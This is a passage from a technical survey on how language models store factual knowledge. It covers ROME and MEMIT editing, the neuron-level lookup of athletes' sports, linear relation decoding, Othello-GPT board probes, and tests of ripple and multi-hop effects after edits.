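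An edit can seem to work only at certain locations because the editing method is weak. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) studied 16 attention heads that earlier work had linked to truthful answers in a model with seven billion parameters. A standard intervention on these heads made answers more truthful, while the same intervention on 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect. Wang and Veitch then used training to find the best possible intervention for each set. With these interventions, the random heads did as well as the selected ones, and both sets nearly matched training across all the heads. They also tried 24 single heads chosen at random, and five were equally effective. They studied truthfulness in general rather than single facts in MLP layers, but the same control could be applied to ROME.

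### Replacing a fact or drowning it out

Neel Nanda argues that ROME inserts a new fact rather than editing the old one. In his view, the new fact is strong enough to override the old one, and the edit may also suppress the old one. He argues more generally that researchers who optimize a model's behavior can't tell whether they changed the stored fact or added something elsewhere that cancels it.

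ROME's formula is consistent with this. The edit replaces the old value for k\* in the edited layer, because Ŵk\* equals v\*. But the residual stream adds up the outputs of all layers, and other layers may still contribute "Seattle". The procedure chooses v\* mainly for its effect on the final answer, so it can succeed by making "Paris" strong enough to outweigh "Seattle".

Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) found good evidence for the objection in *One Mask to Rule Them All*. They trained a mask that sets selected entries of an edited matrix to zero, to make the model prefer the original object again. They trained this single mask on thousands of different edits, then applied it to edits outside the training set.

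In GPT-2 XL, a mask that removed 10% of the edited layer's weights made the model again rank the original object above the edited one for 82% of new ROME edits. The figure was 74% for MEMIT edits, and 79% and 68% for ROME edits to Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5. These facts were not in the mask's training set, so the mask can't have memorized them, and the old associations must have survived somewhere in the network.

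Unedited GPT-2 XL gave the true object an average probability of 0.045, while the model edited with ROME gave the false object 0.87. Holmov and colleagues trace the higher probability to later layers, where attention draws too heavily on the edited signal. When they applied the mask before editing, the success rate fell from 98% to 38%, so the edits depend on this mechanism.

An edited model can return to its old answer without any further change to its weights. In *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing*, Xie, Cao and colleagues (2025) edited a Llama 3 model to name a new US president. The model gave the new answer when asked directly but went back to Joe Biden when the prompt began with the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" In one test, they put a Wikipedia summary of the old answer before each prompt. Models edited with ROME gave the old answer in 55% of cases,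 and those edited with AlphaEdit, a newer method, did so in 73%.

These rates overstate how often edits fail, because Xie and colleagues built the test set from cases where such a reversal had occurred. Mentioning a name also tends to make any model more likely to output it. Xie and colleagues' analysis of the network's internals is more informative. They found that certain attention heads in later layers carried information about the old answer to the end of the prompt, as expected if the edit had left that information in place.

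The best reply to Nanda's objection is that editing can work better when it targets the place where the model looks a fact up. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned selected parts of three models with seven to nine billion parameters. For facts about athletes, they selected the MLP layers where a probe's accuracy at reading the athlete's sport rises sharply, since the model seems to retrieve the sport there. They compared this with selecting the same number of parameters by causal tracing or at random, and with training the whole model.

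Besides paraphrasing the questions, they put them in multiple-choice form. They also retrained the edited model on the original answers to half of the edited facts and checked whether those to the other half came back, as they might if the edit had only suppressed them. They used probes to check whether the model's internal information had changed. Edits to the lookup layers held up best, and their effects inside the model were more consistent with the new answer. Using causal tracing to choose which parts to edit often worked no better than training the whole model.

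Guo and colleagues showed that an edit's location can matter when researchers identify it from intermediate steps of retrieval, and that some edits change more than the final answer. But they used a different editing procedure from ROME, so their results don't show that ROME replaces facts, and much of the objection to ROME still stands.

### Side effects and realistic tests

Even a single edit can damage a model. A common measure of this damage is perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text. Holmov and colleagues found that one ROME edit raised GPT-2 XL's perplexity from 17.8 to an average of 44.5, and in extreme cases to more than a million. The average effect was much smaller in Qwen2.5 (7.43 to 8.07) and Llama 3.2 (9.46 to 9.59).

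Damage also builds up when a model is edited repeatedly. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) describes models gradually losing earlier edits and other abilities, then suddenly collapsing. The gradual phase lasted longer with MEMIT than with ROME, perhaps because MEMIT changes each layer less.

AlphaEdit tries to prevent this. *HoReN* (2026) explains that AlphaEdit computes an update much like MEMIT's, but removes every part of it that would affect a sample of keys from general text. The outputs for those keys then stay exactly the same. In MEMIT's formula, the term C₀ protects existing knowledge by penalizing errors on old keys, but it doesn't rule them out. The *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026) therefore goes too far when it states that MEMIT has no such term. AlphaEdit's guarantee covers only the sampled keys and combinations of them.

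The usual tests also make edits look better than they are. Many use teacher forcing, in which the researcher gives the model the question and the correct answer together and checks the model's prediction for each token. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (2026) points out that these predictions don't depend on what the model has generated. If the answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and the model gets the first word wrong, the test still supplies "Wilhelm" before checking the second. In real use, the model would continue from its own wrong word.

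Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, measured how much such shortcuts matter. They edited models to correct wrong answers to ordinary quiz questions, let them write freely until they stopped, and had another language model judge the result. In a Llama 2 chat model, six editing methods succeeded in 38.5% of cases on average, compared with about 96% under the usual tests. Two methods with very low scores pull this average down. MEMIT reached 55.2%, and a version of ROME that corrects an inconsistency in how the original code computed keys reached 58.5%.

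Cutting the output off at the length of the correct answer inflated ROME's score more than teacher forcing did. In Llama 3, with the bare question as the prompt, letting the model generate its own tokens lowered the score only from 98.5% to 96.7%. When Yang and colleagues let the model finish its output, ROME's score fell from 95.4% to 47.8%. The edited models often gave the right answer and then kept repeating it or added false or irrelevant text. Asked for the first woman nominated to the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of India's parliament, one model gave the inserted answer, Mary Kom, and went on to describe her boxing career.

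ROME did better on CounterFact, succeeding on 84% to 88% of the edited prompts in three models, but on only 42% to 49% of paraphrases. Meng and colleagues reported a score of 96.4, but they used a different model and an easier criterion, under which the new object only had to be more likely than the old one.

The choice of success criterion matters even more after many edits. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (2025) counts an edit as successful only if the model writes the new object, and not the old one, within 50 tokens. After 1,000 edits with MEND, a method that trains a second network to predict weight changes, 51.5% were successful by the probability criterion and 1.8% by the 50-token criterion. *Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (2026) treats free generation as a core measure for this reason.

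Yang and colleagues also made 1,000 edits one after another. Average success under free generation fell to about 10%, and for ROME and MEMIT it was at most 0.2%. MEMIT did better when it made all the edits in one batch, but no combination of method and batch size reached 30%. GRACE, which freezes the original weights and stores its edits in a separate module, preserved the answers to unrelated questions perfectly, but only about 2% of its edits succeeded. Even a successful GRACE edit would reveal little about how the model stores facts, because the original association stays in the weights. A later section compares weight edits with synthetic document finetuning, which trains a model on many texts written as if the new claim were true.

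## Reading facts from the model's representation of a person or thing

In Guo and colleagues' tests, edits held up best when made in the MLP layers where a model looks up which sport an athlete plays. In *Fact Finding*, an interpretability team at Google DeepMind studied this kind of lookup in detail, trying to follow one type of fact through a network from the athlete's name to the answer. They gave the model prompts such as "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", and chose Pythia 2.8B because it was the smallest model that did this task well for a large number of athletes.

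The team started with several thousand athletes and kept 1,500 who play baseball, basketball or American football and for whom the model gave the correct sport a probability above 50%. A few of these correct answers may have been lucky guesses. Each prompt began with an example about Tiger Woods and golf, so that the model would answer with a sport without favoring any of the three.

Athletes suit this purpose because a single part of a name rarely identifies a person. Many people have the first name Michael or the surname Jordan, so the model has to combine the two before it can retrieve Michael Jordan's sport.

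### From a name to a sport

The team found three stages, counting layers from 0. In layers 0 and 1, attention copies information about the earlier name tokens to the last one. MLP layers 2 to 6 then turn the combined name into a vector from which a linear probe can read the sport. From about layer 16, attention heads at the end of the prompt read the sport from the last name token and raise the logit for that sport.

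To find the heads, the team replaced the output of one component at a time with its output for an athlete in a different sport, and measured the direct effect on the final logits. Only a few components mattered much. The most important attention head was in layer 16, and it mostly attended to the last name token. Apart from choosing where to attend, a head applies a linear map, so the team could combine this head's weights with the vectors that the model uses to score the words "baseball", "basketball" and "football". This gave them a linear probe without any training on labeled athletes, so the probe can't have learned the athletes' sports itself. When it replaced everything from layer 16 onwards, accuracy fell only from 100% to 98%.

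The same probe, applied to earlier layers, was about 90% accurate by layer 6 and improved little after layer 8. It did almost as well when the prompt contained only the athlete's name, so the model retrieves the sport when it processes the name, before any question about sport. Such a prompt doesn't mention a sport, so the information has to come from the weights.

The team then removed as much of the network as it could. Replacing the attention outputs from layer 2 onwards with their averages did little harm. With this change and the name-only prompt, accuracy was 85% when the lookup stopped at layer 6, and up to 94% when it included later MLP layers. For two-token names, the team could replace the first two layers with the sum of a vector for the first name, a vector for the surname and a constant. This left five MLP layers with about 50,000 neurons. The reduced model named the right sport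 for 86% of the athletes in a filtered set, where guessing would be right about a third of the time.

The researchers call the output of these early layers a multi-token embedding. It gives a whole name such as "Michael Jordan" a single vector, as an ordinary embedding does for one token. Different linear projections of this vector would give different attributes, such as Jordan's sport or team. The researchers extrapolate this account from sports to other facts about known people and things, but expect that questions requiring several steps may work differently.

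More recently, Hochman and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 needs little further processing of the subject after about layer 5, which suggests a similarly early lookup. The roles of attention and MLP layers may vary between models, though, since Choe and colleagues found a larger role for early attention in Qwen models.

### Two hypotheses about the lookup

The reduced model starts from a sum of name vectors, and no linear function of such a sum can do the lookup. If f is a linear score for basketball, then

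f(Michael Jordan) + f(Tim Duncan) = f(Michael Duncan) + f(Tim Jordan)

If the two real basketball players each score 1, the two invented names must also have scores that add up to 2, so at least one of them scores 1 or more. The network therefore needs a nonlinear step that responds to the combination of names. In principle, one neuron could do this by computing max(0, m + j − 1), where m is 1 if the first name is Michael and j is 1 if the surname is Jordan. The result is 1 for Michael Jordan and 0 for Michael Smith or Keith Jordan.

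Under the single-step hypothesis, many neurons detect combinations of name tokens directly and add all the facts the model stores about the athlete. A separate neuron for every athlete would be wasteful, so each athlete activates many neurons that also respond to other athletes. The correct facts add up across these neurons, while the errors mostly cancel out.

Google DeepMind tested several predictions of this hypothesis. If every neuron worked directly from the name, the five MLP layers would not need one another's outputs. But performance dropped when the team cut the connections between pairs of layers, especially those from layer 2. The hypothesis also predicts that the same neurons matter for every fact about a person. The team took nine facts about Michael Jordan and disabled neurons one at a time. A neuron's effect on one fact was almost uncorrelated with its effect on another, except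 between two facts whose answers were both years.

A more complicated test measured whether the neurons that feed the layer 16 head combine the names themselves. For each neuron, the team computed

A(Michael Jordan) − A(other first name, Jordan) − A(Michael, other surname) + A(other first name, other surname)

where A is the neuron's average activation. The result is 0 if the neuron only adds up contributions from the two names, and positive if it responds specially to the combination. Comparing this quantity before and after each neuron's nonlinear function shows how much of the combining happens in that neuron. The median share was only about 23%, so much of the work had already happened in earlier neurons. The team warns that this experiment involved many subjective choices, but the three tests together are strong evidence against the single-step hypothesis in its simple form.

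Under the "hash and lookup" hypothesis, early layers give every name an arbitrary code, nearly at right angles to all other codes, so that the code for Michael Jordan no longer resembles the one for Michael Smith. Later layers map these codes to facts. In the strong form of the hypothesis, the early layers contain no information about real athletes, so a probe for an athlete's sport should do no better than chance there.

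That prediction also failed. Newly trained probes were right about half the time even on the sum of the name vectors, and their accuracy rose fairly smoothly through the layers, with a larger increase between layers 4 and 5. Early MLP layers also produced larger outputs for known names than for unknown ones, although pure hashing would process both the same way.

A weaker version of the hashing hypothesis remains plausible. The team swapped the surnames of two athletes and measured how far each MLP layer's outputs departed from linearity. On a scale where 0 means perfectly linear and 1 means that the swapped names resemble the originals no more than unrelated names do, most layers scored between 0.6 and 0.7. Layers with randomly shuffled weights scored 0.2 to 0.4, so training seems to have made the layers better at separating names that share a part. The team thinks some hashing probably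 takes place, but says a partial version of the hypothesis is extremely hard to disprove.

A few individual neurons did have a recognizable role. One neuron in layer 5 was more active for a random baseball player than for a random athlete from another sport about 89% of the time. Fixing it at its average value raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. But the neuron also responded to unrelated text, such as the word "External" in the Wikipedia heading "External Links".

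### Why memorization may have no structure to find

The team concluded that it had mostly failed to explain how the MLP layers carry out the lookup. Google DeepMind argues that there may be little more to explain. A network that classifies images can use general properties, such as edges, that many pictures share and that help it classify new ones. Researchers can hope to find these properties in the network's intermediate states. Pure memorization has no such general properties to draw on. For example, knowing LeBron James's team is little help in predicting Donovan Mitchell's.

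An intermediate state in a lookup can therefore be little more than a weighted list of individuals. A neuron might output 3 for LeBron James, 1 for the baseball player Aaron Judge, and other values for other athletes. Each neuron is then a small lookup table, and training has adjusted the tables so that their sum gives the right sport. This description is accurate for any finite list of athletes, but it explains no more than a list of each athlete's sport would.

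The argument shows that a network can memorize facts without readable intermediate steps, but not that it has to. A network with one neuron per athlete would be easy to read, though it would use neurons inefficiently. The neurons might also be organized in some other way, such as many weak classifiers whose outputs add up, and the team had no efficient way to search through such possibilities. The team also had only 1,500 facts, too few to learn much about 50,000 neurons.

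Matching athletes to their sports is not pure memorization, because some surnames point to one famous athlete and a name's cultural origin may also give a hint. The team compares this to English plurals, where adding "s" usually works but "children" has to be memorized. The model's intermediate states might represent these rules of thumb, even if the exceptions have no structure.

A probe can easily read the sport by layer 6, but the team could not find a separate part of the weights that stores it. ROME treats each fact as a single key-value pair in one layer. This may be useful for editing, but it seems too simple to describe how the model originally stored the fact.

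### Selecting the right attribute

If the vector for a name contains many attributes, the model has to pick the one that correctly completes the prompt. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) proposes that it does this in three steps. First, early MLP layers add attributes to the vector at the subject's last token. Second, information about the relation moves to the final token of the prompt. Third, attention uses this information to extract the matching attribute from the subject's vector. In "Beats Music is owned by", for example, information about ownership would move to the final token, and attention would then extract "Apple" from the vector for "Beats Music".

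The attention-blocking experiment mentioned earlier used about 1,200 prompts each for GPT-2 XL and GPT-J. Blocking the last token's attention to the subject lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the other words lowered the probability by 35% to 45%, and this effect peaked in earlier layers. Information about the relation therefore seems to reach the last token before information from the subject does.

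To see what the subject's vector contained, researchers converted it to words as if it were the model's final vector. The top words for "Iron Man" included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". In the upper layers, nearly half of the top 50 tokens also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject. Setting the outputs of ten early MLP layers to zero reduced this share by about 88%, while setting attention outputs to zero reduced it by less than 30%. The measure is rough because a related word need not express a fact. For example, the top words for Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, included "Jakarta" but also "Bangkok".

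For 68.2% of the prompts in GPT-2 XL, at least one attention layer's output at the last token had the model's answer as its top word. That word ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's vector, so attention did more than copy the most prominent word. Geva and colleagues also found that in 30.2% of these extractions, the weights of a single attention head already linked part of the subject's name to the answer. Some associations may therefore be stored in attention weights as well as in MLP layers. This evidence is approximate because they analyzed how each head would act on raw token embeddings, but the heads receive vectors that earlier layers have changed.

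The selection also appears to be less precise than the three steps suggest. *Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2023) found that Pythia 2.8B reaches an answer by adding up several partial contributions. In "The Colosseum is in the country of", some heads attend to the subject and raise the logits of words such as "Italy" and "Rome". Others attend to the relation and raise the logits of many countries, whatever the subject is. A third group does both, and MLP layers at the last token also raise the logits of many countries. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the subject adds 3 to the logits of "Italy" and "Rome", while the relation adds 2 to those of "Italy" and "Spain". "Italy" then has the highest total, 5, although each contribution raises another word by the same amount.

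The heads that read the subject often extract facts irrelevant to the prompt. For example, one still promotes "basketball" when the prompt is about Michael Jordan's country of origin. The heads that read the relation barely depend on the subject. When Chughtai and colleagues replaced the outputs of the most important relation heads with outputs from other prompts, performance did not fall on average. However, their dataset was small and handwritten, and there are signs that these heads depend more on the subject in larger models.

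Part of the probability of a correct answer may therefore come only from the model predicting that some country's name will follow. The part that depends on the subject is better evidence of a stored fact. Chughtai and colleagues also note that this route runs only from the subject to the attribute. They suggest that this helps explain why a model trained on "A is B" often fails to learn "B is A", which the next section covers.

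### Relations as linear maps

If a subject's vector already contains an attribute, a simple calculation might be enough to read it out. Hernandez, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, approximated everything the model does between the subject's vector and its final prediction by

o ≈ βWs + b

where s is the subject's vector at an intermediate layer and o is the final vector, from which the model reads its next token. The matrix W and the vector b depend only on the relation, such as "plays the instrument". To find W, they took eight examples, computed how small changes in s would change o, and averaged the results. The constant β corrects a tendency to underestimate the size of these changes. Unlike a trained probe, this map comes directly from the model's own computation.

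They tested 47 relations in GPT-J, using only facts that the model already completed correctly. For almost half of the relations, the map gave the same first token as the full model for more than 60% of subjects. It did badly on others. GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, but no linear method they tried matched its answers more than 6% of the time. Failures were most common when the answers were names of people or companies, perhaps because there are too many possible answers to encode linearly at one layer. The sports in *Fact Finding*, with only three possible answers, may therefore be an unusually easy case. Researchers are still studying how to predict which relations can be decoded linearly, as in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (2026).

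The same map can test whether the model uses the information. GPT-J associates Miles Davis with the trumpet and Cat Stevens with the guitar. Setting β to 1, Hernandez and colleagues changed the vector for Miles Davis by

Δs = W⁻¹(o′ − o)

where o is the final vector for "trumpet" and o′ the one for "guitar". (In practice they used an approximate inverse.) They counted the change as a success if "guitar" became the model's top prediction. For several relations, such changes worked about as well as inserting the other subject's entire vector.

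They also used the maps to look for facts that the model did not express. Each prompt stated a falsehood twice, such as "The capital of England is Oslo", and then began the sentence a third time. Across 11,891 such prompts, the model ranked the true answer first only 2% of the time. But when they applied the map to the model's vector for the last mention of the subject, the true answer came first 54% of the time and was among the top three 71% of the time. The false statements changed what the model wrote, but often left the true answer, such as "London", readable in its vector for the subject. A later section examines whether the model also represents the false statements as false.

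### Board states in Othello-GPT

Researchers can more easily test whether a network uses what a probe finds when they know exactly what the correct output would be. They know this for Othello-GPT, the board-game model described in the first section. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained it on 20 million games of random legal moves. After training, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before. They also picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained a version without any games that began with it. That version's error rate was still only 0.02%, so memorized games can't explain its success.

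Their nonlinear probes read the board from the trained model almost perfectly, but the same kind of probe got more than 25% of squares wrong on an untrained network. This suggests that the probe wasn't simply computing the board from the list of moves.

Li and colleagues then adjusted the activations until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed, and compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the new board. The predictions had an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the adjustment. For boards that no legal game can produce, the adjustment reduced the average from 2.59 to 0.06. This is especially good evidence because the model could not have memorized what follows such a board.

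After the adjustment, the model's moves closely matched the rules for the altered board. If the adjustment had merely disrupted the network, the moves would probably have become worse. The result is evidence that the model uses the information the probe found, which probing alone can't establish.

The "mine" and "yours" coding that Nanda and colleagues discovered simplified the same test, since adding a single direction to the activations was enough. The coding makes sense because a move is legal if it traps the opponent's discs, whichever color they are. They also found attention heads that attend only to the current player's own earlier moves, or only to the opponent's. They could erase a disc using a third direction, for "empty", which reduced the errors from 2.73 to 0.02.

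They also repeated the intervention in the second half of the game, where the model may have another way of finding legal moves. Changing the board still changed the predictions, with 0.11 errors compared with 1.99.

The result extends beyond one small network. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including Mistral, LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5. They recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy using an unsupervised method, and found that the models had learned similar features. Goldstein and Levinstein use Othello-GPT as a case study of representation in the philosophical sense. On the theories they discuss, an internal state represents something only if it carries information about that thing and affects behavior. Probes provide evidence of the first, and interventions can show the second.

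However, the model computes a board position from the moves in the prompt, while a stored fact such as Michael Jordan's sport comes from its weights. The color of a square can change with every move, and the weights contain a way of keeping track of the board but no record of this game. The closest equivalent in ordinary text is the current location of a character in a story.

Othello-GPT therefore supports the general claim that a network can build a readable representation and act on it, but showing that a language model uses a stored fact requires intervening on that fact, as in the changes to musicians' instruments. The Google DeepMind team also reports that replacing only the part of an athlete's vector that the sport probe reads affects the model's answer.

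## Whether a stored fact shapes answers in other contexts

A model that has stored the capital of France should use that fact in any answer that depends on it, including directions for a traveler. Researchers could test this by editing a model so that it names Marseille as the capital, then giving it the four prompts below. The columns show the answers to expect under three accounts of what the model has stored.

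| Prompt after the edit | Shared stored fact | Phrase-bound association | Memorized route text |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The capital of France is" | Marseille | Marseille | No prediction |
| "How do I get from Lyon to the capital of France?" | Route to Marseille | No route to Marseille | Route to Paris |
| "How do I get from Lyon to Paris?" | Route to Paris | Route to Paris | Route to Paris |
| "Paris is the capital of" | No longer "France" | "France" | No prediction |

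If a model stores a shared fact, it uses one link from France to its capital both to complete "The capital of France is" and to give directions to the capital, so editing that link changes both answers. If it has only a phrase-bound association between the words "The capital of France is" and a city, editing that association changes only the completion. Such a model could still have given good directions to the capital before the edit, by repeating route descriptions memorized from travel websites. Those descriptions lead to Paris, and the edit wouldn't change them.

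The directions from Lyon to Paris should stay the same in every case, because changing the capital doesn't change where Paris is. If the edited model also gives a route to Marseille when asked for directions to Paris, the edit has probably attached "Marseille" to French travel in general. A route to Marseille in answer to the question about the capital would then be poor evidence of a shared fact.

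If a model has been edited to say that Marseille is the capital of France, researchers can ask it for directions to the capital and check whether the whole route fits Marseille. An edit that only makes the word "Marseille" more likely after "capital of France" could produce a muddled route, such as a train north to Marseille that arrives at the Gare de Lyon, a station in Paris. If the directions draw on the same stored fact, they should describe a train south along the Rhône. Researchers could also start the journey in a small village, since a model is unlikely to have memorized directions from there to "the capital of France".

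Someone who accepted the new capital would no longer complete "Paris is the capital of" with "France", though they might truthfully say "the Île-de-France region". But a model may store the link from Paris to France separately from the link from France to its capital, so an unchanged answer here is weaker evidence against a shared fact than an unchanged route is.

No published study appears to have run this experiment on the capital of France.

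### From Berlin to the Eiffel Tower

The closest experiment edits GPT-J to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. *Locating and Editing Factual Knowledge in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022), an early version of their paper on ROME, includes two texts the model wrote after this edit. The model continued a sentence about getting from Berlin to the tower by describing a train journey to Rome. It continued another, about what stands across from the tower, by naming the Vatican and then mentioning the Colosseum, gelato and the Roman Forum.

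Meng and colleagues take this as evidence that the model does more than repeat the inserted sentence. That seems right for these two prompts, since the inserted sentence mentioned neither trains nor the Vatican. But the model got details of the journey wrong. It directed the traveler to "Rome Centrale", although the main station is called Termini, and it gave a travel time of under six hours for a trip that takes most of a day. The edit seems to have changed the destination, and the model then seems to have made up a plausible journey.

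These two texts are demonstrations and can't show how often an edited model gives a consistent route. They also lack a control like the directions from Lyon to Paris. An equivalent control would ask the edited model for a route from Berlin to Paris, and the answer should still lead to Paris.

Meng and colleagues also tested on a larger scale whether edited models use a new fact indirectly. They gave the models prompts that depend on the fact without asking for it, such as a question about where to eat lunch near the Eiffel Tower after an edit that places the tower in Rome. They then compared the wording of the models' answers with reference texts about subjects that really have the new property. The comparison shows whether an answer resembles writing about Rome, but a model could score well by mentioning Rome often, even if its directions made no sense.

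### Edits work in one direction

Both demonstration prompts contain the words "Eiffel Tower". In informal tests, mostly on GPT-2, the edit had no visible effect on prompts without those words. When prompts gave the city and left the model to supply the landmark, it wrote about the Colosseum for Rome and still placed the Eiffel Tower in Paris.

Another of these edits changed the stored mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux to English. The model answered "English" when the prompt named her, but still answered "French" when the prompt identified her only through a film she had appeared in.

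A ROME edit takes effect when the model produces a particular key, and a prompt without the subject's name doesn't produce that key. "Paris is the capital of" doesn't contain "France", so a ROME edit to France's capital would probably leave its completion unchanged. "How do I get from Lyon to Paris?" is an easy control for the same reason. Adding "France" after "Paris" would make it harder, because that word triggers the edit. In one informal example, a model was edited to place the Louvre in Rome. When it was then given a remark about the Louvre followed by "Barack Obama is from", it answered "Rome".

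Facts learned in ordinary training can also be one-directional. A model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often can't supply A when asked about B, a failure researchers call the reversal curse. For example, a model that learned from one biography that a composer wrote an obscure song might name the song when asked about the composer, but fail to name the composer when asked about the song. The one-way route from subject to attribute that Chughtai and colleagues describe may help explain this.

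Training text often mentions France before Paris and Paris before France, so a model has probably learned a link in each direction. An edit that changes the link from France to point to Marseille leaves the link from Paris in place. The model then names Marseille as the capital of France but still completes "Paris is the capital of" with "France". A person would see the two orders as different wordings of one fact, but the model may have to learn each order separately.

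Some critics think that editing a model to name Dubai as the capital of France only makes "Dubai" more likely after one particular phrase. They predict that if the model were asked to write a letter to a friend from "the capital of France", it would not set the letter in Dubai. The text about Berlin and ROME's high scores on paraphrases count against this view. The letter prompt also contains "France", so it should trigger the edit. A letter from "the city where the French parliament meets" would be a harder test, but a less clear one, since a country's parliament can meet outside its capital.

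### Ripple effects

Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, systematically tested the consequences of edits. Their test set, RippleEdits, contains 2,000 recent changes to a public database of facts and 2,000 false statements, 1,000 of them about popular subjects. Each edit comes with about 19 to 27 test questions on average.

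Cohen and colleagues illustrate the questions with an edit that gives the musician Prince a new brother. Some questions test whether the edit changes the other answers it should, and others test whether it leaves answers about Prince's mother and his sister Tyka unchanged. They counted only edits that had succeeded on the direct question, and only test questions for which the model could already produce the necessary facts. The table gives the percentage of correct answers in GPT-2 XL for four of the six types of question.

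| Type of question | Example | MEND | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical consequence | Who is the new brother's sibling? | 39.1 | 26.5 | 29.0 |
| Fact about the new object | What is the profession of Prince's sibling? | 17.0 | 37.9 | 35.3 |
| Fact leading to the subject | Who are the siblings of Paisley Park Records' founder? | 13.6 | 37.7 | 39.1 |
| Other fact about the subject | Who is Prince's mother? | 34.4 | 37.6 | 39.1 |

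All three methods were at least 86.8% accurate in every setting when a question used another name for the same subject, such as "Prince Roger Nelson". Their average scores over all question types were between 38 and 66 across the models tested.

The last row of the table shows damage that CounterFact largely misses, because its specificity score covers neighboring subjects. RippleEdits tests other facts about the edited subject itself. After a ROME edit, GPT-2 XL answered only 37.6% of these questions correctly, although it had answered all of them correctly before the edit. For the France edit, such a test would check that the model still gives the euro as the currency and French as the language.

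When ROME was used to edit GPT-J, accuracy on logical consequences was 53.8% for randomly chosen subjects but only 5.5% for popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an edit to a popular subject affects more related facts. France is a very popular subject, so an edit to its capital would probably be difficult.

When an edited model failed to answer correctly, it usually avoided the question or made a new error instead of returning to the old fact. Cohen and colleagues examined 200 failures of ROME in a LLaMA model with seven billion parameters. The model gave the old answer in 20.5% of them. In 45% it avoided answering, for instance by writing that the answer was unknown, and in 34.5% it gave a different wrong answer or unrelated text. Many of the edits therefore disturbed related facts without updating them.

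Cohen and colleagues also tried stating the new fact in the prompt, in a sentence beginning "Imagine that", without changing the weights. On the randomly chosen subjects, LLaMA's average score was 82.5 with this method and 48.7 with ROME, so the model could work out many of the consequences when the prompt contained the new fact. The word "imagine" also suggests treating the fact as fiction, so the result shows that the model can draw consequences but is little evidence of what it has stored.

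### Questions that need several facts

*MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tests edits with questions that depend on a chain of two to four facts. For example, after an edit that replaces Boris Johnson with Rishi Sunak as British prime minister, the answer to "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" should change too. Answering this two-hop question requires one fact linking the office to Sunak and another linking Sunak to his wife.

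The researchers first made sure that GPT-J could recall every unedited fact in each chain of facts. They then inserted up to four false facts per chain and asked a question that required combining the facts. They worded each question in three ways and counted the model as correct if it answered any version correctly. Before editing, GPT-J answered 40.5% of the questions correctly. After editing with ROME, it could recall all the individual facts, including the new ones, in 84.6% of cases, but it answered only 7.4% of the combined questions correctly. With MEMIT, the figures were 91.3% and 7.0%.

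The results were more extreme for real changes of office holders. ROME inserted all of these facts, but accuracy on the combined questions fell from 34.3% to 0.3%. Zhong and colleagues conclude that current methods are "hard coding" new facts into the weights instead of integrating them with the information already stored there.

The drop may overstate the damage from editing. GPT-J could have answered some of the original questions without combining facts, because many news stories mention the British prime minister and Carrie Johnson together. No such text exists for a newly invented chain of facts, so the score before editing may include answers from shortcuts that the edited model can't use.

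Editing still lowers accuracy when the model writes out its reasoning. On the questions about false facts, the unedited GPT-J answered 39.5% correctly with written reasoning, and the model edited with ROME answered 19.9%. On the questions about changes of office holders, the unedited model answered 46.8% correctly with written reasoning, and the model edited with MEND answered 38.2%. Without written reasoning, the model edited with MEND answered 16.0%.

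Zhong and colleagues also built a system called MeLLo, which leaves the model's weights unchanged and keeps the new facts in a separate list. It has the model split a question into parts, answer each part, and check each answer against the list. With MeLLo, GPT-J correctly answered 38.9% of the questions about false facts, almost as many as the unedited model did when it wrote out its reasoning. GPT-J could thus reason fairly well from a new fact once it was written down.

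### Why the order of the facts matters

The structure of a transformer suggests why writing out intermediate steps helps. To answer "What is the capital of the country that contains Lyon?", the model has to identify France before it can look up the capital. If it identifies France in a layer above the one that ROME edited, the result doesn't pass through the edited matrix at that token. The model then has to retrieve the capital from higher layers, which the edit didn't change. Writing "France" avoids the problem because the model processes the new token from the lowest layer up, including the edited layer.

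On this account, edits should fail more often when a question reaches the edited subject indirectly. The RippleEdits results are mixed. In GPT-2 XL, ROME did equally well on questions that started from the edited subject and questions that led to it. MEMIT scored lower on the indirect questions for popular subjects (21.2%, against 45.2% on the direct ones) but higher for random subjects (49.8% against 30.5%).

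*On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) makes a more direct comparison between 240 questions from *MQuAKE* that need the edited fact first and 359 that need it second. It scores each step as well as the whole question, which makes it possible to distinguish a model that has lost one of the facts from a model that recalls both but doesn't combine them. The experiments in GPT-J also vary which layers receive the edit and add redundant copies of it, which could help if the subject becomes available only in a later layer.

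"How do I get from Lyon to the capital of France?" may be one of the easier indirect questions. "The capital of France" is such a common phrase that early layers might encode it almost as another name for Paris, much as they combine "Michael" and "Jordan" into a representation of one person. The phrase also ends in "France", the word that triggers the edit. Asking for a route to the capital of the country that contains Lyon would better test whether the model uses the fact when it has to infer the subject.

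### Combining facts without writing out the steps

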